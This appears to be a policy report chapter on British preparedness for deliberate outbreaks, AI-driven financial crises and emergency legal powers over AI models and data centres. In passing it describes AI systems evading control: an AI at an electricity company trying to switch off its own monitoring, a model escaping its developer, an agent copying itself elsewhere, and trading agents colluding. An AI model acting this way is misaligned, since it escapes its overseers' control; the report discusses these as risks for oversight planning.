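Much of any pandemic plan, from hospital beds to laboratories, would also be useful after a biological attack, as all-hazards planning intends. The British government's funding for health protection therefore also pays for defence against attacks.

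But a pandemic plan rests on assumptions that might not hold in a deliberate attack, including that there will be some warning. A natural pandemic will most likely start abroad, which gives British officials days or weeks to watch it, learn how it spreads and prepare. A deliberate outbreak could start in Britain, and officials would first learn of it from patients there.

Pandemic planners expect several waves, but not that someone will start a new outbreak on purpose. After a natural wave, a government can refill its stocks and let exhausted staff rest. If an attacker is still free, a second outbreak may come when stocks are lowest, possibly with a different disease. Recovery then depends as much on the police catching the attacker as on the health service, and ministers would have to keep some supplies and staff in reserve without knowing whether they would need them.

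If an attacker released a disease in several places, it would be more likely to be detected, provided the monitoring system could recognise it. If each of three places had a 42% chance of being covered by monitoring like the American system, there would be an 80% chance that at least one was covered. But containment would be harder, because the regions couldn't lend one another specialists.

The most difficult case is a disease that someone has designed to defeat the usual countermeasures. Stockpiled drugs and vaccines might not work against it, and planners who had relied on them would have to change their plans during the emergency. The ability to develop new treatments quickly would help, as would protection that works against almost any infection, such as good masks and clean indoor air.

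Small attacks need different preparations. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected fewer than 25 people, far too few to trigger a pandemic plan, yet cleaning up afterwards cost billions of dollars. The authorities also had to work out who had been exposed, decide which buildings were safe and find the sender. In any attack, doctors' need to treat people and clean the site at once may conflict with detectives' need to preserve evidence. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend that officials rehearse handling this conflict.

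Exercise Pegasus rehearsed a pandemic in Britain. The government could test its readiness for an attack by running a similar exercise without telling participants whether the outbreak was natural. On the second day, the organisers could report cases of another disease in a different city and measure how long participants took to call the police.

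## AI-driven disruption of financial markets

Share prices can collapse in minutes, much faster than the weeks a disease outbreak takes to spread across a country. In Britain, the Bank of England, the central bank, has the main responsibility for containing a financial crisis. Its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. In the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the FPC examined how AI could create such threats.

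AI could cause a financial crisis in three main ways. Many firms' trading models could sell at the same time, attackers could use AI to disable a bank or a payment system, or an AI or cloud company that many firms rely on could fail. The Bank has strong tools against a simultaneous sell-off, but weaker ones against an attack or the failure of an AI or cloud company.

The AI industry could also cause an ordinary market crash, even if no AI system traded anything. Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, warned in November 2026 that investment in AI could threaten financial stability if the returns disappoint, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). A fall in AI companies' shares could then trigger selling by AI trading models.

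### How selling causes more selling

Suppose a fund sells some of its shares whenever prices fall. Its sales push prices down further, so other funds with similar rules sell too. If each 1% fall triggers sales that cause a further *k*%, an initial fall of *s* leads to another of *ks*, then another of *k*²*s*, and so on:

total fall = *s* + *ks* + *k*²*s* + … = *s* / (1 − *k*)

A 2% shock becomes a 4% fall if *k* is 0.5 and a 10% fall if *k* is 0.8. Once *k* reaches 1, each round of selling is at least as large as the one before, so the formula sets no limit on the fall.

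AI could raise *k* by making firms behave alike. Suppose each firm that uses a particular model adds 0.05 to *k*. With 10 such firms, *k* is 0.5. If six more firms buy the model, *k* rises to 0.8, and the same shock causes a fall two and a half times as large. The six firms needn't have been reckless, since each may simply have bought the best model available. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published on 26 November, warned that AI agents could destabilise markets together even if each one did what its owner intended.

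AI could also leave the authorities less time to react. If *k* is 0.8, the first four rounds of extra selling bring the fall to 6.7%, about two thirds of the total. The authorities would have four days to act before that point if human managers took a day over each round, but only 40 seconds if AI agents took ten seconds.

The formula is much too simple to forecast a crash, mainly because *k* changes as prices fall. *k* drops as low prices attract buyers and as sellers eventually run out of things to sell. But it rises if funds that bought shares with borrowed money have to sell when their lenders get nervous, or if dealers who normally buy stop doing so. The formula also covers only one market, whereas a fund that loses money on shares may sell government bonds to cover the loss.

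Recent crashes show the same process occurring without AI traders. The Bank of England recorded that AI-related shares fell sharply after the American midterm elections in November 2026, and that some hedge funds worsened the fall by selling to reduce their borrowing. Funds that use borrowing to magnify daily price movements did the same during a fall in South Korea. Neither fall spread far to other markets, so the selling was evidently well short of the point where it has no limit. Borrowing makes that point easier to reach. In August, Bailey had warned that investors were borrowing more to buy shares, according to the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), an international body that coordinates financial authorities and that he also chairs.

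### The flash crash of 2010

The best-known example of automated selling is the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the trading, but increased their holdings by only about 200. Because the program's target was tied to volume, it sold faster as trading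 rose. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

The main share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5–6% within minutes. As buyers withdrew, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below their values moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

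At 2:45 the futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Prices then began to recover, and by 3 p.m. most shares were close to their earlier values. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

A five-second pause was enough to stop the 2010 crash, which is encouraging because it suggests that authorities can halt rapid automated selling by briefly suspending trading. But terrible news hadn't caused that crash, so buyers had good reason to return. If a cyber attack had just disabled a large bank, they might have used the pause to decide to sell as well.

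The selling program was also crude. A modern AI agent would probably notice that the price had collapsed and stop selling, which would make crashes smaller. But a capable agent might also work out that other funds were about to be forced to sell, and sell first. Jonathan Hall, then a member of the FPC, warned in November that AI trading agents could collude, increase volatility and make it harder to find someone to trade with (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

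Nobody knows which effect would be larger. The Bank is trying to find out through Project Logos, a collaboration with the Bank for International Settlements in which AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets. Its results will depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble the ones that firms use, and firms have good commercial reasons to keep theirs secret. Even so, simulation is a much less damaging way to learn about these agents than waiting for a real crash.

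### How much autonomy firms give to AI

Firms have not yet given AI agents much freedom. In October 2026 the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, published a survey of firms' use of AI. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% of firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Some 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

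The FPC concluded that the use of agents in the most important parts of the financial system was still limited. That seems right, although the survey counts firms, not money, so one large investment bank among the 2% could matter more than dozens of small insurers. In March the committee had already expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on agents in payments and markets (the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026)).

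Customers may also use agents of their own, for example to move their savings to the safest or best-paying account. This would be useful, but if two million agents acted on the same rumour and each moved £5,000, they could take £10 billion out of a bank in minutes. Withdrawals can already be very fast mostly without AI, as when customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California took out $42 billion in a single day in March 2023. Some banks have restricted outside agents' access to accounts. The FPC wants to be able to trace which agent made a transaction, for whom, and with what permission. Without that information, a bank facing heavy withdrawals could not easily tell whether its customers were frightened or their agents were faulty.

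### A cyber attack on a bank or on payments

A successful attack on a large bank would stop its customers from paying for things, and might make customers of other banks withdraw money in case theirs was next. An attack on a shared payment system could be worse. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, pays claimants through the banks, so a failure of the shared system could stop those payments even if the department's own computers were working. A second bank account, which a minister recommended in December, would not help in that case.

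Serious cyber attacks are becoming more common. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), said the National Cyber Security Centre had reported more than 200 nationally significant incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024. The FPC found in the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) that frontier AI had increased the risk further.

In the 2026 *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey told the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on how quickly firms find and fix weaknesses, whether new AI abilities are more useful for attack or defence, and how soon attackers get access to frontier models. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) used three scenarios to explore how these might develop, which is better than relying on a single forecast because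 the answers could change with the next model. By November, the FPC thought access was getting easier for attackers as downloadable models improved.

Bailey made his most direct appeal in a letter of 28 August 2026 to the finance ministers and central bankers of the G20 group of large economies. *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (Vasques, 2026) reported on the letter before the group met in North Carolina. Bailey called for preparation for "more severe scenarios", with "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). He also wanted firms to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on machines with nothing installed, because an intruder may be hiding in any software a firm keeps. Rebuilding this way is slow and expensive.

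Bailey's letter also asked authorities to support the safe release of models worldwide, according to the FSB's summary, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). A month later he called for rigorous testing of frontier models (Ingham, 2026, *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*). The FPC repeated the call in November and named AISI among the organisations that should do the testing. Tests can show whether a model is good at hacking into banks, but they are less useful for predicting what happens when hundreds of copies trade with one another, so the simulations are needed too.

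The Bank is also working with the industry to define the minimum that has to continue or restart soon after a severe failure. It began with payments and government bond trading. This is all-hazards planning, so it should also help after an AI-enabled attack.

### The failure of a shared supplier

Banks increasingly rent their computing and their AI from the same few companies. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that, in an October survey, third-party AI had reached 53% of the systems whose failure would matter most. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* describes an October 2025 outage at a cloud company that affected many financial firms at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has noted more recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft.

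Sharing a supplier can make each bank more reliable but the banking system as a whole less reliable. Suppose 20 banks run their own computers, and each bank's computers fail on 1% of days, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 fail on the same day is too small to matter. If all 20 move to a cloud company that fails on only 0.1% of days, each bank fails a tenth as often, but about once every three years they all fail on the same day.

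An AI supplier could also fail without going offline. If it released a faulty update, fraud-detection systems at a dozen banks might start blocking legitimate payments. Staff would probably take longer to diagnose this than an outage, because every system would appear to be running.

Britain has responded with rules for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury chooses them, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (which supervises banks and insurers) and the FCA oversee the services they provide to finance. The first four were Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, with oversight starting on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The Treasury added five more on 17 November, including BlackRock and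 Bloomberg (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). BlackRock is better known as an investor, but many other firms use its software to manage their portfolios.

The FPC acknowledged that these rules would only partly address some of the risks from frontier AI. For example, they do nothing about criminals who download free models, and they can't quickly give a bank a second supplier. From 18 March 2027, firms will have to report which important suppliers they depend on, which should give regulators a much better idea of where a single failure would do the most damage.

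### Which tools work against which problem

| Tool | Many firms selling at once | Cyber attack on a bank or payments | Failure of a shared supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halts | Interrupt the selling and give buyers time | Prevent trading at false prices, but don't remove the attacker | Prevent trading at false prices, but don't restore the service |
| Emergency lending and bond purchases | Reduce forced sales | Support a sound bank that is losing deposits | Support firms that are temporarily short of cash |
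| Stress tests | Show whether banks could absorb the losses | Show whether firms could recover in time | Show which services would stop |
| Rules for critical suppliers | Little effect | Help if the attack comes through a supplier | The main preventive tool |

American shares did not fall far enough in the flash crash to trigger a market-wide trading halt, so regulators later lowered the first threshold from a 10% fall to 7%. The halt lasts 15 minutes, and exchanges used it four times in March 2020 as Covid-19 spread. The London Stock Exchange pauses trading in individual shares. Halts can also add to selling, because investors who expect one may rush to sell first, and those who can't sell shares may sell other assets.

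Emergency support addresses the cause of the selling. In September 2022 the price of British government bonds fell, and pension funds that had borrowed against them had to sell some, which pushed the price down further. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying £19.3 billion of bonds over 13 working days. It can now also lend directly to pension funds and insurers in a crisis so that they don't have to sell. The main drawback is that firms may take bigger risks if they expect a rescue.

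Banks' capital, the shareholder money that absorbs losses, reduces the need for rescues. In November the FPC judged that banks could keep lending even if conditions became substantially worse than expected. At the same meeting it completed a review that will lower large banks' main capital requirement by about half a percentage point of their risk-weighted assets, and it argued that cutting the requirement much further would be dangerous. The reduction slightly weakens protection against a market crash, but extra capital would not have restarted a broken payment system.

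### Parliament's criticism of the regulators

The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise financial policy, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* in January 2026, after an inquiry that received 84 written submissions (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The committee accused regulators of a "wait and see" approach that exposed the public and the financial system to harm (HFW, *AI in financial services*).

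The committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by automated systems (Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026)). It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical suppliers by the end of the year.

Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She pointed to the Bank's regular surveys, its work with AISI, its analysis of how AI might affect the economy, and its simulations of "herding", in which agents all trade the same way. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had also published two scenarios of AI-enabled cyber attacks for firms to use in their own tests. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and promised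 to include AI in the Bank's existing ones, but did not commit to a separate AI test.

The Bank had done more than wait, but most of what Breeden listed was research, discussion and guidance, and the government had not yet designated any suppliers. Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, replied that the Bank was "grasping the nettle" to some extent, and directed most of her remaining criticism at the Treasury's "inertia" (The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026)).

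The committee has since got much of what it wanted. The Treasury had designated nine suppliers by November. In October the Bank was still considering a stress test of AI's effects (Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026)), and a month later it confirmed that its 2027 operational resilience test would include frontier AI. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) adds that the authorities will rehearse coordinating during several simultaneous cyber attacks.

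However, the 2027 test is about cyber attacks and interrupted services. The committee had asked for tests of market shocks, for which the Bank still relies on its simulations and scenario analysis. The Bank should run a test of AI-driven selling before many more firms let agents trade on their own. It could ask large funds what their models would do after a 2% fall, add up the sales, and then ask what the models would do after those sales. The answers would give a rough estimate of *k*.

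International bodies have less power to impose requirements. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) gave the G20 a report on monitoring the use of AI in finance (*FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, 2025). It has since drawn up 12 practices for firms that adopt AI, but national authorities decide whether to enforce them. That is a weakness because a New York fund can sell British bonds without giving a British regulator the right to inspect its trading model.

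### Finance in the National Risk Register

The register treats finance mainly as a service that might stop working. Its financial entries cover technical failures and cyber attacks at large retail banks and at the shared systems that process payments and trades. The new "digital resilience failure" entry also includes a shutdown of financial systems. No published entry describes a market crash caused by AI or any kind of automated trading.

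This omission matters less than the lack of an entry for loss of control. The FPC already assesses the danger to financial markets, publishes its conclusions and can act on them, and the Treasury leads on financial services, so writing another scenario for the same people would add little.

Departments outside finance may not plan for a market crash. A severe one could bankrupt companies that run care homes or supply hospitals, just when the government found it harder to borrow. The FPC noted in November that rising public debt was already reducing governments' ability to respond to shocks. A scenario in which an attack stops payments while markets are falling would give those departments something useful to plan for.

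### Why markets are easier to rescue

Financial authorities have three advantages that health and cyber agencies lack. First, exchanges can suspend trading to give people time to think. Health agencies can't pause an epidemic, and although the DWP could take its website offline, doing so cut off the people who needed it. Second, the Bank of England can create as many pounds as it needs within hours, although creating too many for too long risks inflation. Training experienced incident responders or developing a new vaccine takes much longer. Third, exchanges can cancel absurd trades afterwards, but hospitals can't undo infections and departments can't recall stolen data.

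The Bank also has clearer authority. It supervises the most important firms and can require them to prepare, whereas America's cyber plan depends largely on private companies volunteering information.

These advantages apply mostly to panics. If attackers corrupted the records of a payment system, the Bank would need the same scarce specialists as any other victim, and its emergency loans might not help, because they also have to go through a payment system.

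## Legal powers to intervene in an AI emergency

The Bank of England can give orders to the banks it supervises. No British regulator supervises the companies that run frontier models in the same way, so in an emergency the government would start by asking for their help.

Suppose attackers are using a commercial AI model to break into the control systems of several water companies, and some of the computers running the model are in a data centre near London. A minister might want the AI company to hand over records of what the attackers asked the model, to close their accounts, or to block the model for everyone in Britain. If none of that worked, the minister might want the data centre to switch the machines off.

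Most companies would probably hand over the records and close the accounts within hours, since few would want to be known for helping to cut off a city's water. The law matters if a company refuses, or if it fears being sued by innocent customers whose accounts it also closes. The police can ask a judge to order a company to produce records, but that power is for investigating a crime rather than stopping one. For anything more drastic, ministers would probably turn to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004.

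### What the Civil Contingencies Act allows

Part 1 of the Act requires councils, the emergency services and other local bodies to plan for emergencies. Part 2 lets the government make emergency regulations, temporary laws that take effect before Parliament votes on them.

Part 2 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in some part of the country, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare means loss of life, illness, injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption to transport, communications, health services, or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. The cause doesn't matter, so a serious attack on the water supply would count whether or not anyone used AI. The November attack on the DWP probably would not have counted, because benefit payments mostly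 continued.

Ministers must then meet four conditions. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. The regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some part of it. The need must be urgent. Existing law must either be too slow to rely on or risk being too weak. Normally the King makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay.

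Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including taking or destroying private property, provided each measure is proportionate. They can't conscript people, ban strikes, amend the Human Rights Act, or create an offence with a penalty of more than three months in prison. On the face of it, ministers could use them to make the data centre near London disconnect the model and to make the AI company's British staff hand over records.

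The government must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as it reasonably can. They lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and Parliament can amend or cancel them. Even with approval, they expire after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones if the conditions still hold. Anyone affected can challenge them in court.

No government has used these powers, not even during Covid-19. *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* (Mason, 2026) cites the legal scholar Clive Walker's explanation that politicians dislike admitting a crisis may be beyond their control and are reluctant to accept the scrutiny that comes with the Act. In the water example, ministers would be using an untested law on an unfamiliar technology while the attack continued, and government lawyers would have to decide what "disconnect the model" means in a legal text. The lawyers could write most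 of that text now, and may already have done so in secret.

### Whether the Act is enough

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a study of how well the country could handle an AI emergency. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary by Whittaker, quotes the study's finding that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". The study also called the present safeguards, which rely heavily on AI companies' voluntary commitments, "imperfect and fragile".

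The Centre wanted a new AI law to give ministers emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. TIME, which saw the study before publication, reported that officials would be able to stop the public using a model during an emergency. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. The proposals follow Britain's biological security strategy in covering how to anticipate, prevent, prepare for and respond to threats. The Centre also wanted leading AI companies to take part in regular tests of the response.

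In July 2026, the government considered the Civil Contingencies Act broadly fit for purpose. The government seems to have the better legal argument for machines on British soil. Regulations made under the Act can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, so they could surely compel a company to answer questions or suspend a service.

The Centre has the better practical argument, because the Act's powers start so late. An AI company's staff might discover that their newest model can plan an attack on a water system, though nobody has yet used it to do so. If the minister asked to see the test results, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether an emergency was "about to occur", and the company could wait while they did. The Act also can't make companies report such a discovery, or build the means to cut off one group of users without cutting off everyone, and those duties have to be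 in place before an emergency.

The proposed Defence Readiness Bill might fill part of the gap. The Strategic Defence Review called for the Bill in 2025, with "powers in reserve" to keep public services running, protect critical infrastructure and mobilise industry. Mason reports that its scope is unclear, that the government will not introduce it before 2027, and that it could then take years to pass. The Bill is mainly meant for war, so it might not cover an AI emergency with no enemy behind it unless ministers decide to include such emergencies during drafting.

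Mason also cites a warning from 1939. Britain entered the Second World War with detailed plans, the forerunners of the War Books that officials are now rewriting, and with matching emergency laws. The planners had assumed that people who had never seen the plans could carry them out, but Ronald Wells, a Home Office civil servant who helped to prepare them, said this proved wrong. Officials will probably do no better at disconnecting a model if they first read the procedure during an attack.

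### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government has put most of its effort into the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. The Bill also extends the rules to data centres above a certain size and to the larger managed service providers, which run other organisations' computer systems. A minister told the House of Lords in July, in a debate published by Westminster Brief, that it would also cover "large load controllers". These companies manage large flows of electricity to or from smart appliances, so an attacker who got into one might be able to switch on thousands of car chargers at once. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that regulators could also designate important suppliers to any of these organisations as "critical suppliers".

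Organisations covered by the Bill would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, compared with 72 hours under the American law. Even 24 hours is slow for an attack by AI agents. If the agents broke into another company every half hour, they could reach 48 companies before the first report was due. The deadline is still worth having, because many victims would otherwise say nothing for weeks.

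The Bill still leaves out large parts of the economy. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records the Commons debate of 16 June, in which one MP put the cost of the 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at £1.6–2.1 billion. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, said the Bill would have made no difference to that attack or to the one on the retailer Marks & Spencer.

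Government services are outside it too. After the attack on the DWP, the Prime Minister's Office promised an amendment committing the government to review whether they should be covered. The reporting duty would be useful even without fines, which would only move public money from one part of government to another. It would also be inconsistent for the government to tell water companies that the rules are essential while exempting the department that pays pensions.

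#### Reporting AI incidents and near misses

The Bill's reporting rules measure an incident mainly by its effects, such as how many people lost a service, for how long and over how large an area. In evidence to Parliament, PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, argued that these rules would miss important warnings. For example, an AI system at an electricity company might try to switch off its own monitoring, and an engineer might notice in time. No customer would lose power, so the company would have nothing to report, and five other companies would keep using the same model without knowing about the attempt.

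PauseAI UK wanted an incident to count as significant if an AI system failed in a way new to that sector, even if someone prevented the harm. It also wanted the NCSC's incident team to pass the technical details to AISI within 72 hours. An amendment debated in June would have required nearly the same thing. The group's point about near misses doesn't depend on its interest in making AI look dangerous. Airlines report near misses because they are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

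In October the Cabinet Office said it would explore using the Bill to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and to protect essential services against loss of control. A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from happening again, and further legislation and a consultation would follow.

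In an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes a much broader clause. By her account, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. If a British energy company used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. These powers could give officials the early information that the Civil Contingencies Act can't. How much they get will depend on how the later legislation defines a near miss. If the definition includes every wrong answer from a chatbot, regulators will receive thousands of useless reports, but if it requires actual damage, they will receive hardly any.

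#### Where the Bill stands

The Bill has moved slowly. Parliament carried it over from the previous session, and it was still at report stage in the Commons in May 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science research office. MPs debated it again in June and the Lords took it up in July. At the end of November it had not become law, and the government was still planning to amend it. Many of its main reforms will need secondary legislation before they take effect. The Bill would therefore not help if the attack on the water companies happened this winter.

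### The proposed power to shut down data centres

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a more direct remedy. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would have let the government give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, including two Conservatives, a member of Plaid Cymru and an independent. Computer Weekly reported that Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, also backed it.

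A minister could use the power only with reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a "catastrophic risk". This term covers large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

In a debate on 2 June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies* (2026), Sobel told MPs that most people would be surprised that no such power exists. He said it would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres as well as AI-driven cyber attacks, and that ministers could use it if they had sufficient evidence that something was about to go wrong.

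But the text applies only once a network has been compromised, so evidence of a coming attack would not be enough. It also covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. A model that escaped from a developer's own computers before release, one of the cases Sobel seems most worried about, would probably not qualify. Nor would a model that was teaching someone to grow a dangerous virus, because no network would be compromised.

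The best part of the amendment is that it would make data centre operators prepare. They would need equipment that could carry out a shutdown and a secure line to the minister, and they would have to run regular exercises. PauseAI UK had pointed out that nothing in the Bill requires anyone to have a fallback, or a way to disable an AI system, in place before a crisis. A hospital that can't run without its compromised AI system has a strong reason to leave it on. Part 4 of the Bill already lets ministers give directions for national security, which might cover some shutdowns, but such a direction would be of little use if nobody could carry it out safely.

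The amendment evidently did not get into the Bill. MPs debated it on 16 June along with more than a dozen others, and by September members of the Lords were calling for the same kind of power (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The Cabinet Office then rejected the idea, saying that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC. The BBC thought the government's opposition made the power unlikely to become law.

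The government's reason is good if the danger is a superintelligent system built in California, but much weaker if the machines doing the damage are in Britain, for example in Slough. Most emergency powers only partly address a threat. Closing British airports wouldn't stop a pandemic, but ministers would still want to be able to do it.

### Australia's infrastructure law

Australia has gone further than Britain in letting the government, as a last resort, direct the owner of a critical asset to take action during a serious cyber incident. This power comes from its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act. It is unclear whether the Act covers the right companies for an AI emergency.

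In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argue that Australian law does not treat the computing behind frontier AI, or the running of the models, as a distinct source of risk. They want the government to make sure that its rules on managing risk, sharing information and emergency assistance clearly cover large AI computing providers and other AI services the country depends on.

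They make a similar complaint about the government's crisis framework, which sorts emergencies by hazard. The category closest to an AI emergency is a cyber incident, meaning an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or data. A model that coaches someone through making a biological weapon affects none of these, and officials who handled it as a cyber incident would call in the wrong experts. Sobel's amendment has the same flaw, which suggests that cyber law is a convenient but imperfect place to put AI powers.

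Grundy and Sadler also list milder measures than a shutdown, such as changing a model's settings, going back to an earlier version, or isolating the affected systems. Ministers would need these measures far more often than a shutdown. If they can only order a whole data centre to be turned off, they will hesitate, probably rightly, to give that order.

### Where an order would stop working

The effect of even a perfectly drafted power would depend on where the model runs. The table shows how the orders in the water example would apply in three cases, assuming ministers have made valid emergency regulations.

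| Order | Model in a British data centre | Model run abroad by a foreign company | Downloaded model on the attackers' own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over records | Enforceable | Depends on the company or its government | The company has no records |
| Close the attackers' accounts | Enforceable | Depends on the company or its government | There are no accounts |
| Block the model in Britain | Enforceable, but defenders lose it too | Possible in part, but attackers abroad keep it | No effect on the attackers |
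| Shut down the data centre | Works until the attackers move elsewhere | Britain can't order it | No effect |

The leading frontier models belong to foreign companies, mostly American. Britain could threaten a company's business in the country, which would give a large firm a real incentive to comply, but the threat may take weeks to work. The American government can act much faster. In the June debate, Onwurah mentioned its recent decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. A government with authority over a developer can evidently restrict its models, and Britain may be among the countries that lose access. Grundy and Sadler recommend that Australia set up lines of communication for AI incidents, especially with the United States. In the water example, doing the same would probably help Britain more than any new domestic power.

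Openly released models are even harder to control, because neither the developer nor any government can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Closing accounts would stop some of the attackers who buy illegally resold access to commercial models, but British orders would have little effect on those who use downloaded ones.

A shutdown also harms innocent people, because data centres hold patient records and run payment systems, and a single building may serve hundreds of organisations. Defenders need the models too, to find security flaws. In Smith's example, somebody used OpenAI's tools in October to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language used on an estimated 70% of websites. If ministers had blocked those tools in Britain that week, attackers abroad could still have used them to exploit the flaw.

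Restricting a model is therefore worthwhile only if:

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds if the model stays available, *q* is the chance if it doesn't, *L* is the loss from a successful attack, and *C* is the cost of the restriction. For example, an attack might cost £5 billion and a restriction £200 million. If the attackers have no good substitute and their chance of success falls from 60% to 20%, the restriction saves £2 billion on average and is clearly worth its cost. If they switch to a downloaded model within the hour and their chance falls only to 58%, it saves £100 million on average, which is less than it costs. If the defenders relied on the model more than the attackers did, *q* could be higher than *p*.

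These numbers are invented, and ministers would not know the true ones during an attack. But the calculation suggests that they should first ask how quickly the attackers could replace the model. As downloadable models improve, attackers will more often be able to do this very quickly, which will weaken the case for blocking a commercial model. There is a stronger case for shutting down a particular group of machines when an AI agent is running on them without anyone's permission, provided that it has not already copied itself elsewhere.

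### The danger of abuse

A government that can switch off data centres can also switch off the newspapers, messaging services and opposition parties' websites that run in them. A minister could honestly mistake a software fault for an emergency, or could falsely declare an emergency during a wave of protests. Much of the evidence would be secret, so the public would find it hard to tell at the time whether the minister had made a mistake or abused the power.

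This worry has some historical basis. Mason notes that governments between the wars used the Emergency Powers Act 1920 repeatedly, mainly against strikes. By the end of the Second World War, ministers had made 377 sets of regulations under the emergency law of 1939, including one on the price of bacon in Northern Ireland. But the 1920 Act did not let ministers make striking a crime, and the 2004 Act kept that limit.

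Smith makes a related objection to the government's October amendment. She accepts that the government has a role in reducing AI's risks, but criticises the very broad discretion the amendment would give ministers and the short time Parliament had to examine it. She also fears that developers will keep their best models out of Britain. Research she cites from the Centre for the Governance of AI found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. If the British figure rose much, the country's defenders would have worse tools than their attackers. Still, most releases arrive on time, and a duty to report near misses seems unlikely to drive many companies away.

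Sobel's amendment included safeguards. Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister would have to give Parliament the reasons and try to arrange a debate in each House. The High Court could cancel or change the government's requirements and award compensation.

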